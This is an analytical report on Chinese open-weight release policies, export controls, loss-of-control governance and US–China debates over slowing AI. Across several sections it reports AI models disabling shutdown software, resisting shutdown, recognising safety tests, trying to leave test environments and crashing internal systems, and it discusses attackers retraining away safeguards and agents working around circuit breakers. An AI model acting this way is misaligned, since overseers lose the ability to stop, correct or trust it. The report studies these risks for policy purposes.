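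Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable defences known, because an attacker cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Removing knowledge after training works much less well. In research that Tse and colleagues cite, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best removal methods. Filtering also has limits, since a user can supply the missing information in a prompt, and nobody yet knows exactly which training texts produce which abilities.

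The framework's most debatable choice is to leave loss of control out of its list of risks. Tse and colleagues say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this danger worse than closed release does, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. The list covers only risks that openness increases, so a danger equally great for closed models would not belong on it. But the red lines they borrow from the general framework include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still go into the red zone.

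Even so, the explanation is weaker than it looks. Loss of control means, in part, that people cannot readily stop a system, and the framework itself says that nobody can recall open weights and that users may ignore a correction. A company that discovers a dangerous tendency in a hosted model can shut it down the same day. A model's behaviour can also depend on how the operator sets it up. In Fangcun's tests, reported by The Straits Times, V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of trials after a warning that shutdown was coming, but in only 2% when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. With open weights, every operator decides whether to include that instruction. This doesn't prove that openness increases the danger overall, since outside researchers might find such tendencies sooner, but the concern is serious enough that a cautious framework would have included it.

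### DeepSeek's conditions for release

DeepSeek has long said it is committed to openness. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an earlier statement on its website, it calls itself a team exploring AGI and "adhering to an open-source approach". It had released almost all its large models as open source. The policy summary of 3 December 2026 keeps the commitment but adds conditions.

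The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Yicai, DeepSeek defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer a model, modify it or shut it down. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models already available and assigns it to one of three levels. The table combines accounts from Yicai and the Chinese technology site IThome.

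| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
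| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | The committee's approval and an analysis showing an adequate margin of safety below the red line |

DeepSeek assesses the risk of offering a model through its own online service separately from the risk of publishing its weights, so a model could pass one assessment and fail the other. Before publishing weights, the company tests the model in all four areas without the filters used on its servers, because published weights don't include those filters. Yicai says this applies to every model DeepSeek intends to publish, while IThome's summary mentions it only at L2. Yicai's version is more plausible, because the reason for the test applies at every level.

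An attacker who removes the outer filters can also remove any refusals DeepSeek trained into the model. Tse and colleagues call for testers to retrain the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. Neither Yicai nor IThome describes such a test in DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is inclined to. That distinction is sensible for a model on DeepSeek's own servers, but it is less reassuring for published weights, because an attacker can train a model that is capable of deception to be inclined to deceive.

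The levels are also relative. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model falls to L1, although its hacking ability hasn't changed. This makes sense for a single company, because a criminal who could already download the rival's model gains little from DeepSeek's. But if every lab reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to approve. Tse and colleagues warn more generally that small increases in risk can add up across releases even when each one looks acceptable.

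The policy would already affect some of DeepSeek's models. The company said in September that V4.1 Flash had set a record among open models on cybersecurity tasks, which would have put it at L2 or higher for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's models are further from L3. In British government tests, V4 Pro was still months behind closed models in hacking, so the strictest condition has probably not stopped DeepSeek from releasing a model yet. How soon it does may depend on which models DeepSeek counts as the frontier. If it includes those that American labs offer only to selected customers, its own models will take longer to reach L3.

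Under the policy, publication remains the normal outcome at L1 and possible at the other two levels, so *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026) goes too far in calling the policy a "major reversal". But DeepSeek does now commit to not going ahead with a release if the risk is unacceptable, an exception that Liang's reasons for openness had not included.

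### Who decides, and who can check

DeepSeek and Zhipu seem to draw on the same ideas. Faisal quotes DeepSeek as saying the question is "rarely whether to release, but through which channel and on what terms". Tse and colleagues had written that the relevant question is often which release channel is appropriate, not whether to release at all. Yicai lists DeepSeek's reasons for staying open as academic research, economic innovation, transparency and society's defences, which also closely follow the framework. DeepSeek may have borrowed from the framework, or Concordia AI may have advised both companies.

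The framework offers advice to any developer of frontier open-weight models, but it contains no promise by Zhipu to follow that advice. DeepSeek's policy applies only to DeepSeek, which has said that it will act on it. DeepSeek's policy also covers loss of control as a separate risk. The framework covers accidents that DeepSeek's four categories do not obviously include, such as safeguards that weaken when a customer retrains the model for an innocent purpose.

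At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people, including a chair and two deputies, makes the decision. Yicai reports that the members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts. According to National Business Daily, the same committee both carries out the policy and supervises it. Its members therefore check their own work, and those from the product team may want the release they are judging. Tse and colleagues also leave the decision with the developer, but they recommend a third-party audit for a model that surpasses the best closed models.

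Outsiders can check some of this. They can estimate a new model's level by comparing its published scores with those of its rivals, and once the weights are out they can repeat the tests without filters. They cannot check the most important judgment before it takes effect. The policy, as quoted by Faisal, requires an "internally documented margin of safety", so the public may see the decision without the reasoning. DeepSeek also says that its red lines rest on expert judgment that will change. That is honest about the state of the science, but it allows the company to move a line when it becomes inconvenient. The framework sets a higher standard for disclosure by recommending detailed model cards and full access for auditors before release, but it cannot enforce either.

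DeepSeek has taken one step towards outside checking. It commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro and agreed not to change or veto the findings, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Concordia AI found that the version launched in August was much safer than the one from April, but still resisted shutdown in some cases. It also warned that technically skilled users could get around the safeguards behind the improvement. This is more convincing than a company's report on itself, partly because the results are not all flattering. But the report came out at the end of November, fifteen weeks after the launch, so it couldn't help people deciding in August whether to download the model, though DeepSeek may have seen the findings sooner.

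### The export draft and the autumn's releases

In October 2026, between GLM-5.3's staged release and DeepSeek's policy, the Ministry of Commerce proposed new export controls. The draft would ban exporting AI capable of serious cyberattacks and, according to Ding and Anderson, could also limit the overseas use of large language models that officials consider "world-leading". Published weights are available in every country, so a limit on exporting a model would probably prevent its developer from publishing its weights at all.

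The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of models, but was not doing so. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) had already suggested in July, after the launch of Kimi K3, that limits on openness might now be necessary.

The government's own motives are mixed. A New York Times report relayed by UDN says officials fear that hackers, fraudsters and terrorists will use open models inside China, and that the models could escape censorship and give politically subversive answers. Sheehan, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that Beijing would never give the public unrestricted access to models if they really had dangerous abilities in hacking or biology. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking groups in Asia,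 told Ding and Anderson that he thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets to keep for itself.

In November, a month after the draft appeared, Tencent made Hy4 worse at hacking and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They could have been acting out of caution, preparing for a new rule, or both. Bloomberg's main finding was that such releases followed the government's proposal, but the proposal may have come too late to prompt them. Both companies limited what their models learned, and training a large model takes weeks or months. If they filtered the data for the main training run, they probably decided to do so before October, perhaps because they had heard that the draft was coming. If they changed only the last stage of training, a month could have been enough. Zhipu took precautions with GLM-5.3 two months before the draft, so the draft cannot explain them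 unless officials had already discussed it with the company.

The draft apparently does not cover biology, so safety is a better explanation for Tencent's tests on it. Safety also fits the choice of filtering, which Tse and colleagues recommend for weights that strangers will be able to modify. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun told Bloomberg that filtering offered a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though not a complete solution. But filtering is weak evidence of conviction, because Moonshot gave up little by doing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in the world in early December, and few of Moonshot's customers pay for help with breaking into networks.

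It is harder to tell whether the filtering worked. The companies claim to have reduced their models' offensive skill and improved their defensive skill, but attack and defense both start with finding a flaw. A model that writes and understands software very well may relearn much of the rest of what an attack requires with a little extra training. Outside testers could test this by retraining K3.1 Pro on hacking material and measuring how quickly its offensive skill returned.

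Commercial interest best explains Alibaba's decision to withhold the new Qwen's weights. The company earns money when customers run models in its cloud, and it had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba also reduced the new Qwen's offensive abilities, which should have made publication safer if hacking was the worry, yet it still withheld the weights. Alibaba may have had other dangers in mind, or wanted to avoid the draft's "world-leading" category, but it didn't need either reason to keep another model closed.

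DeepSeek's policy is the hardest to explain by a single motive. Its strictest level begins at the global frontier, close to where the ministry's category of "world-leading" models might begin, so by following it DeepSeek would already have a procedure for the models most likely to attract officials' attention. DeepSeek also hopes to list in Shanghai in early 2027 and has good reason to look responsible. But neither the draft nor the listing would require it to test for loss of control. Commercial interest explains the policy less well, since Liang has told investors that he sees no definite benefit in closing the models. That could change if DeepSeek's business changes, and the policy would then give it a respectable reason to keep a profitable model private. Yicai similarly questions whether companies will keep their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

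The tighter American rules on renting computing power abroad, in force since 19 November, make all these motives harder to infer. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a source told Reuters that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, might now come in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. If a flagship model doesn't appear in 2027, its developer may have judged it too dangerous to publish or may not have finished training it. DeepSeek could remove this doubt about its own models by announcing when its committee rejects one.

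## Loss of control and calls to slow down

DeepSeek first included loss of control in its own list of risks in December 2026, more than two years after official Chinese documents described the danger. Chinese officials seem to have grown more worried since those documents came out. They rely on standards, testing and human supervision, while some American researchers and executives now want to develop the strongest models more slowly.

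### What the official documents cover

The central text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Reuters traced the early wording on loss of control in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published in The Tribune on 14 September 2026, the same day the committee published version 3.0.

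| Date | Document | Content on loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | The same scenario after a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and a new principle of preventing loss of control | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" as a risk of agents | Government guidelines |
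| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows signs of improving itself | Guidance |
| Drafting had begun by September 2026 | National standard for agent safety | Safety requirements for agents | Mandatory once adopted |

The core of version 2.0 pairs each risk, including loss of control, with technical countermeasures, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. To guard against loss of control, the drafters want people to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also grade AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to a system's use, intelligence and scale. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expects this grading to lead to many new national and industry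 standards.

Companies can legally ignore the framework, though Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer compare it to a voluntary American guide but expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster. They also note that loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the document, and that political content has been the main concern of China's binding AI rules. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can measure companies against version 3.0 even though it is not law.

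The May 2026 policy is more concerned with everyday business. Three agencies issued it, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of AI Plus, the campaign to spread AI through the economy. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent has made on its own and should have the final say.

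A commentary published on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, gives examples of what can go wrong. An agent might make a mistaken trade, schedule equipment badly or leak private data, and hackers might attack it. Some of these failures could be expensive, but people can usually stop them and repair the damage. "Operational loss of control" therefore covers more than AI systems that nobody can readily stop or reverse, and the failures it covers are often milder. They are also easier to regulate, because a company can test for them today.

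Officials have also begun to discuss the more serious kind of failure as a present concern. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems elsewhere. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models that optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for watching whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The 2024 version said only that a dangerous future AI could not be ruled out. Yet the principles of version 3.0 still call innovation and development the "first task" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务).

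In early November, China's main economic planner said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers, Ding and Anderson reported. That month the government also warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival, according to Hoje Macau. The newspaper does not identify the document the warning came from, so the warning's authority is unclear.

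### An engineering fault or a threat to survival

The American warnings give more specific odds. NDTV reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's AI testing agency until 2026, goes further in a set of November lectures. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thinks building AI as fast and as easily as possible would create about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He wants developers to slow down now, while they build the security and governance they would need to stop later.

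Chinese experts have gone further in discussing the stakes of AI than Reuters suggested when it summed up the Chinese official view as treating AI as a manageable risk instead of an extinction event. The summary is accurate about the remedies. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that version 2.0 aims to protect humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

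The disagreement is about whether ordinary engineering controls would be enough. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks and a circuit breaker catches 99% of those cases. If agents carry out a million tasks a day, they will do something dangerous about 100 times, and the circuit breaker will miss about one. A bank could tolerate one mistaken payment a day if it could reverse the payment, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable if a single failure were permanent and affected everyone.

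The calculation also assumes that the agent isn't trying to defeat the breaker. If an agent works around its controls, the 99% figure could be meaningless. When Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, even the safer August version resisted shutdown in some cases. Hoje Macau reported a Fudan University study in which leading models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, could recognise that they were undergoing safety tests. These results show that whether shutdown controls and safety tests work can depend on how the model behaves, though they don't show that a takeover is likely.

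The engineering approach still has a practical advantage, because a regulator can ask a company to demonstrate that it can stop an agent, whereas nobody knows how to certify that a model has reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Chinese officials can also delay products. In 2023, companies waited months to launch chatbots while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI, but they could keep improving their models in the meantime.

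Standards also have to be enforced, and Lingua Sinica argues that economic targets often override safety in practice. Its example is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into driverless cars in 2025. Late that year, one of Hello's test vehicles ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, even though China already had safety standards for such cars. One accident can't establish how well Chinese standards work overall, but it is a reason to ask how officials would enforce the planned standard for agents, which Tse says would be the first mandatory one in the world.

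### Beijing's response to Amodei

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026), an NPR report, says he predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" and that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) says he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

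Chinese officials mostly responded to the second half of the essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. According to Stan, the commerce ministry took the essay as new evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. That inference was odd, because the essay was one executive's and President Trump attacked calls for government to slow AI down on the same Monday that Guo spoke. Trump said a slowdown might let China overtake the United States, while Chinese state media said Amodei's plan would hold China back. Both claims could be true, because Trump meant slower American development and the Chinese critics meant the chip controls.

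The chip controls also give the strongest grounds for the charge of self-interest. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Restrictions on chips would hurt those competitors and do Anthropic almost no harm. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

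China Daily, a state newspaper, made the same charge about the call for a slowdown. In an article quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it described the essay and the support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk as a coordinated response to Chinese competition, meant to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it did not dismiss the danger, and it called for China and the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

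Two American companies reported training delays that autumn that are hard to explain as public relations alone. OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, according to Yicai. If Anthropic's delay carries through to the next release, it would take up two months of a lead of about three. A company that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to postpone its model. However, the explanations come from the companies themselves, so outsiders cannot rule out other causes.

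In an essay published the day after Amodei's, state security minister Chen Yixin warned instead that American models could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure and that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. In the passages NPR quotes, the danger comes from people who control powerful AI. A slowdown that left American companies ahead would do little to reassure him. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would consist of if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

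### Liu Shengyu's post

The sharpest response from inside a Chinese lab is a post that Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, published on his personal blog on 13 September, after the company released V4.1 Flash. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it for ChinaTalk. The translated passages mention Anthropic but not Amodei's essay, so Liu may not have been responding to it.

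Liu imagines two extremes for society. In one, which he calls communism, AI greatly raises production and living standards. In the other, which he compares to the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies control most resources and nearly everyone else has only weak AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and says Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI or AGI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". NDTV reports that he fears Anthropic reaching AGI first. In Zhang's translation, he objects more specifically to Anthropic controlling the technology, and prefers DeepSeek's open models for that reason.

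Liu, who writes kernels, expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He says he keeps going because if he slowed down or sabotaged the training, other companies would develop the same models and his career would end anyway. Coordinated pacing is supposed to solve this problem. If everyone races only because everyone else does, they could all be better off under an agreement that they all kept. Liu rejects the likely leaders of such an agreement, and in the translated passages he doesn't consider one led by anyone else.

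His two futures also leave out the danger that worries Christiano. They differ in who benefits from AI, but people remain in charge in both. Giving everyone a powerful model would reduce the power of any one company, but it would not make a model that resists shutdown easier to stop.

The post was Liu's own opinion, not company policy. By 18 September, DeepSeek had not commented and the post was still online. Most of the comments Zhang found on Chinese technology forums supported Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. People who comment on such a post are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, but the reaction suggests that combining a safety proposal with a demand for chip controls made some of the people who build Chinese models less willing to believe the safety part.

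### Chinese calls for caution

It is unclear whether the head of any Chinese lab has endorsed a slower pace. The clearest appeal came from Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute, not a lab that trains frontier models. In his Party newspaper article of 30 September, he warned that AI could have a "Chernobyl moment" if countries put competition ahead of governance. According to Colville, he wanted people to stay involved in any recursive self-improvement. His condition for superintelligence is that people must first be certain they can control it, which is a stricter demand than a slowdown.

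The November report from Wuzhen also urged caution, but it did not represent the views of the companies whose staff contributed to it. In the reported parts of his warning about harm, Tencent's Yao Shunyu did not call for slower development. Tang Jie's September remark about low-level safety problems seems to point the other way, though it is available only in translation.

### Who gains from a slowdown

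Arithmetic supports the Chinese complaint about front-runners. If the leader is three months ahead and both sides halve their speed, the follower needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's present level. The lag in time doubles, even though the gap in capability stays the same. If only the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up in six months. This helps explain why Amodei wants chip controls as well as a slowdown, and why Chinese companies would see the combination as a way of keeping them behind.

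The second case may exaggerate the leader's risk. Followers learn from stronger models by reading published research and, American agencies allege, by training on the models' answers. If the leader stops releasing better models, followers may slow down too.

Liang Wenfeng's account of DeepSeek fits the complaint. He told investors that computing power was his main constraint, so DeepSeek is already developing AI more slowly than he would like. A general slowdown would add a second restriction on top of chip controls. But Liang also argued that no single company could take most of the profit from AI, because competitors would keep undercutting one another. If he is right, Liu has less reason to fear an Anthropic monopoly, at least while several companies stay close to the frontier.

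The complaint does not address the safety objection to Liang's own plan, in which AI eventually builds its successor. DeepSeek's December policy sets red lines and allows the company to hold back a release, but the conditions Yicai describes apply to releasing models. They would come too late to prevent failures during training, such as when one of DeepSeek's models brought down internal systems. Liang expects progress to be gradual, which could give DeepSeek time to notice trouble, but the company would still have to decide what counts as trouble. In the Gelonghui transcript he said that DeepSeek had no formal organisation and ran on an unwritten vision. That may suit researchers looking for new ideas, but it is a poor way to decide when they must stop.

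The objection applies even more directly to Tang, who wants models to train themselves faster than human engineers can work. He admits that this creates new risks for oversight and has pledged money to study them, but he has not said what result would make Zhipu stop. Colville reported that Alibaba's researchers compared several companies' models in September and found Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most likely to try to leave its test environment to find answers. Alibaba competes with Zhipu, and the researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Zhipu could repeat the test on each new model and suspend self-training whenever the tendency grew, which would put into practice Tang's promise to develop capability and alignment together.

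American labs are open to the same criticism. Anthropic also uses AI to develop AI, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. On 30 November Amodei proposed considering a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which also falls short of a stopping rule. The difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they delayed training for safety reasons. A Chinese lab could reject American leadership and chip controls and still publish the test result that would lead it to suspend its own training.

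## Spreading AI widely or winning a decisive lead

Dario Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, and since 2024 he has explained what they should do with that lead. No head of a Chinese lab is known to have published a comparable plan. Liang Wenfeng instead describes a market with so many suppliers that no company could take most of the gains. If the same were true of countries, no country would hold a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to set terms for everyone else.

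### What the American labs would do with a lead

The American labs' mission statements are nearly interchangeable. OpenAI's April 2018 Charter commits the company to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic said in September 2023 that its purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Google DeepMind said on its website in 2025 that it aimed to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Most Chinese labs could adopt any of these statements. The differences appear when leaders discuss who should reach AGI first.

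Amodei has the most developed argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would then use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that accepted its terms. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would eventually do better by joining than by competing. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added that democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully and still finish first.

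The other two labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have put it differently. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. By March 2025 it was warning the White House that without access to copyrighted training data "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI", as quoted in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in 2025 of an international project for the last steps to AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. According to ChinaTalk, he resigned from Google on 5 August 2026, and a recent biography describes him as convinced that powerful technology should stay with those who understand it most, which would put experts in charge whichever country they came from.

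Leaders of American labs also promise wide access. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence should be "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", which sounds very much like Liang. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models that August. But OpenAI and Anthropic want many people to use their best models while keeping the weights private, whereas DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have mostly published theirs. People who use a closed model depend on the company that runs it, as foreign users found when Anthropic briefly restricted some of its models at the US government's request.

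### What three months would be worth

Amodei's argument depends on how much of an advantage a lead of a few months can give. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and that a single number can measure capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19), which is hardly noticeable. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable (2³), which could be decisive.

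Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line, because AGI would be an evolving ecosystem that competitors can copy. It notes that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It also says that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Two or three months is at the low end of estimates of the gap. The timing does not show that the controls failed, since the gap might have narrowed even more without them.

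The nuclear comparison can also support Amodei. As the Lowy Institute points out, the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if another power had built the bomb first. A short monopoly can therefore matter a great deal if it coincides with a crisis. But the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so a country with a decisive weapon may not be willing to dictate terms with it. The comparison is weakest on speed, because Amodei expects AI to help design its successors, which a bomb cannot do.

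Another risk of his plan is that a country would have a strong reason to sabotage a rival's data centres or steal the rival's models if it believed the rival was months from a permanent advantage. That reason would become stronger as the coalition's lead looked more convincing.

### The Chinese alternative

The case for spreading AI widely has to be pieced together from several people's remarks. Its economic basis is Liang's argument about undercutting. ChinaTalk interprets him as expecting America to stay ahead in capability for now, while China becomes a "token factory" for the world and makes intelligence cheap, as it did with manufactured goods. A commentator quoted by OODA Loop likens AI, as Liang sees it, to a tide that no single company can ever own.

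All of this is about profit. The same reasoning would apply to power only if no army or government could do much more with the best model than with the second best, and Liang does not argue that. He did say in 2024 that a company which gives its work away will have "soft power", according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described wide use more concretely at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said his team published a model with only 1.8 billion parameters because many students wanted to graduate on time but lacked the computing power to experiment on a larger one. The team added Korean after developers in Korea told him Qwen did not understand it at all. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. Qwen3 handles 119 languages and dialects, though no African ones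 yet. He thought a company that did not aim to help all of humanity might do better not to start.

Liang is less attached to having many suppliers than this suggests. In The Low Down's unconfirmed transcript, he says that China has "far too many" companies building foundation models and that the duplication wastes resources. He counts about three such companies in America and expects China to end up with three or four. Together, the Chinese and American labs would still be enough to prevent a monopoly, but these few companies would supply nearly everyone.

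Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at AGI-Next that he expected the difference between the best model and a slightly worse one to matter more and more to business customers. A very good model might get eight or nine of a worker's ten daily tasks right, he said, and a weaker one five or six. The worker can't tell in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so somebody has to check all ten. Many Americans therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly worse one costs $50 or $20. If Yao is right, Liang's undercutting works best for chatbots and least well for office work, where most of the money may be.

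Open releases could also strengthen the American case for seeking a lead. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer in December 2025 that when DeepSeek publishes a model with no sign of safety tests, American companies can say that dangerous models will exist anyway, so they may as well race. He thought such releases also made chip controls easier to defend.

### Diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, provides the main scholarly support for valuing wide use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have their largest effect decades after invention, once many ordinary industries have adopted them (diffusion). Wide adoption depends more on a large supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones. He rejects the view that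 a country rises by inventing a new industry and dominating it while profits are high. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production more widely and became the stronger economy. Japan led several electronics industries in the 1980s, but the United States used computers in more of its economy.

In an interview published by the Harvard Kennedy School, a scholar applies similar reasoning to AI: "Model performance and AGI are not the end game – diffusion is". The scholar says American policy has slowed the leading Chinese labs but may harm American interests in the long run.

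Ding argued in 2023 that China had a "diffusion deficit", because it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, though readers often take his theory to mean that China is winning. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds it unclear whether China has a diffusion advantage in AI, because surveys contradict one another. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But "using" could mean a trial in one department or a system that the whole company relies on, and only the second would add much to national power.

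Ding's historical cases only partly apply to AI. Electricity could not design better generators, so a country that adopted it late could still catch up with the inventors. If AI can do AI research, its most important adopter is the lab that built it, which could start using the model the same day and needs no national workforce of engineers. AI might also replace the engineers whose numbers decided the earlier contests. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the resulting prediction that, although China appears to lead in diffusion, the United States leads in self-improving AI and will soon pull further ahead. The article treats this as reasonable but adds that some Chinese researchers are pursuing self-improvement by another route, with AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

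Spreading AI widely would still matter if AI could improve itself. Even a very capable model cannot make chips without a chip factory, and a country gains little from a new drug that it cannot manufacture. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers the phrase "winning the future" because it covers both building good models and spreading them through society. He warns that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

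### What Chinese researchers said about the gap

At AGI-Next, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. In the translated discussion, no panellist objected that leading was the wrong goal.

Yao thought the probability was "quite high" because China quickly reproduces whatever others have shown to work and often improves on it. But he wanted to see a breakthrough in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and more people willing to bet on unproven ideas. When asked which company was most likely to lead the next change in method, he named OpenAI, his former employer.

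Lin called it "a dangerous question" and said 20%, which he considered very optimistic. He estimated that America might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He also said that American labs put a huge amount of their computing power into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. The two disadvantages multiply. If American labs spent half of their computing power on research and Chinese labs spent a tenth (invented shares), American labs would have 50 to 500 times as much computing power for research.

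Tang Jie was even more pessimistic about the present. In his keynote, he said China's open releases had made some people think that it had overtaken America, but "our gap might still be widening" because most American models were closed. He said Chinese labs work in open source partly to make themselves feel good. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates him more mildly, as saying that the gap may not have narrowed. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global (2026) also mentions a risk that the gap will widen. All of these remarks came before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which did well against the best public American models, but public tests can't show whether Tang was right because they don't cover models that closed labs have not released.

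### Whether China is racing to AGI

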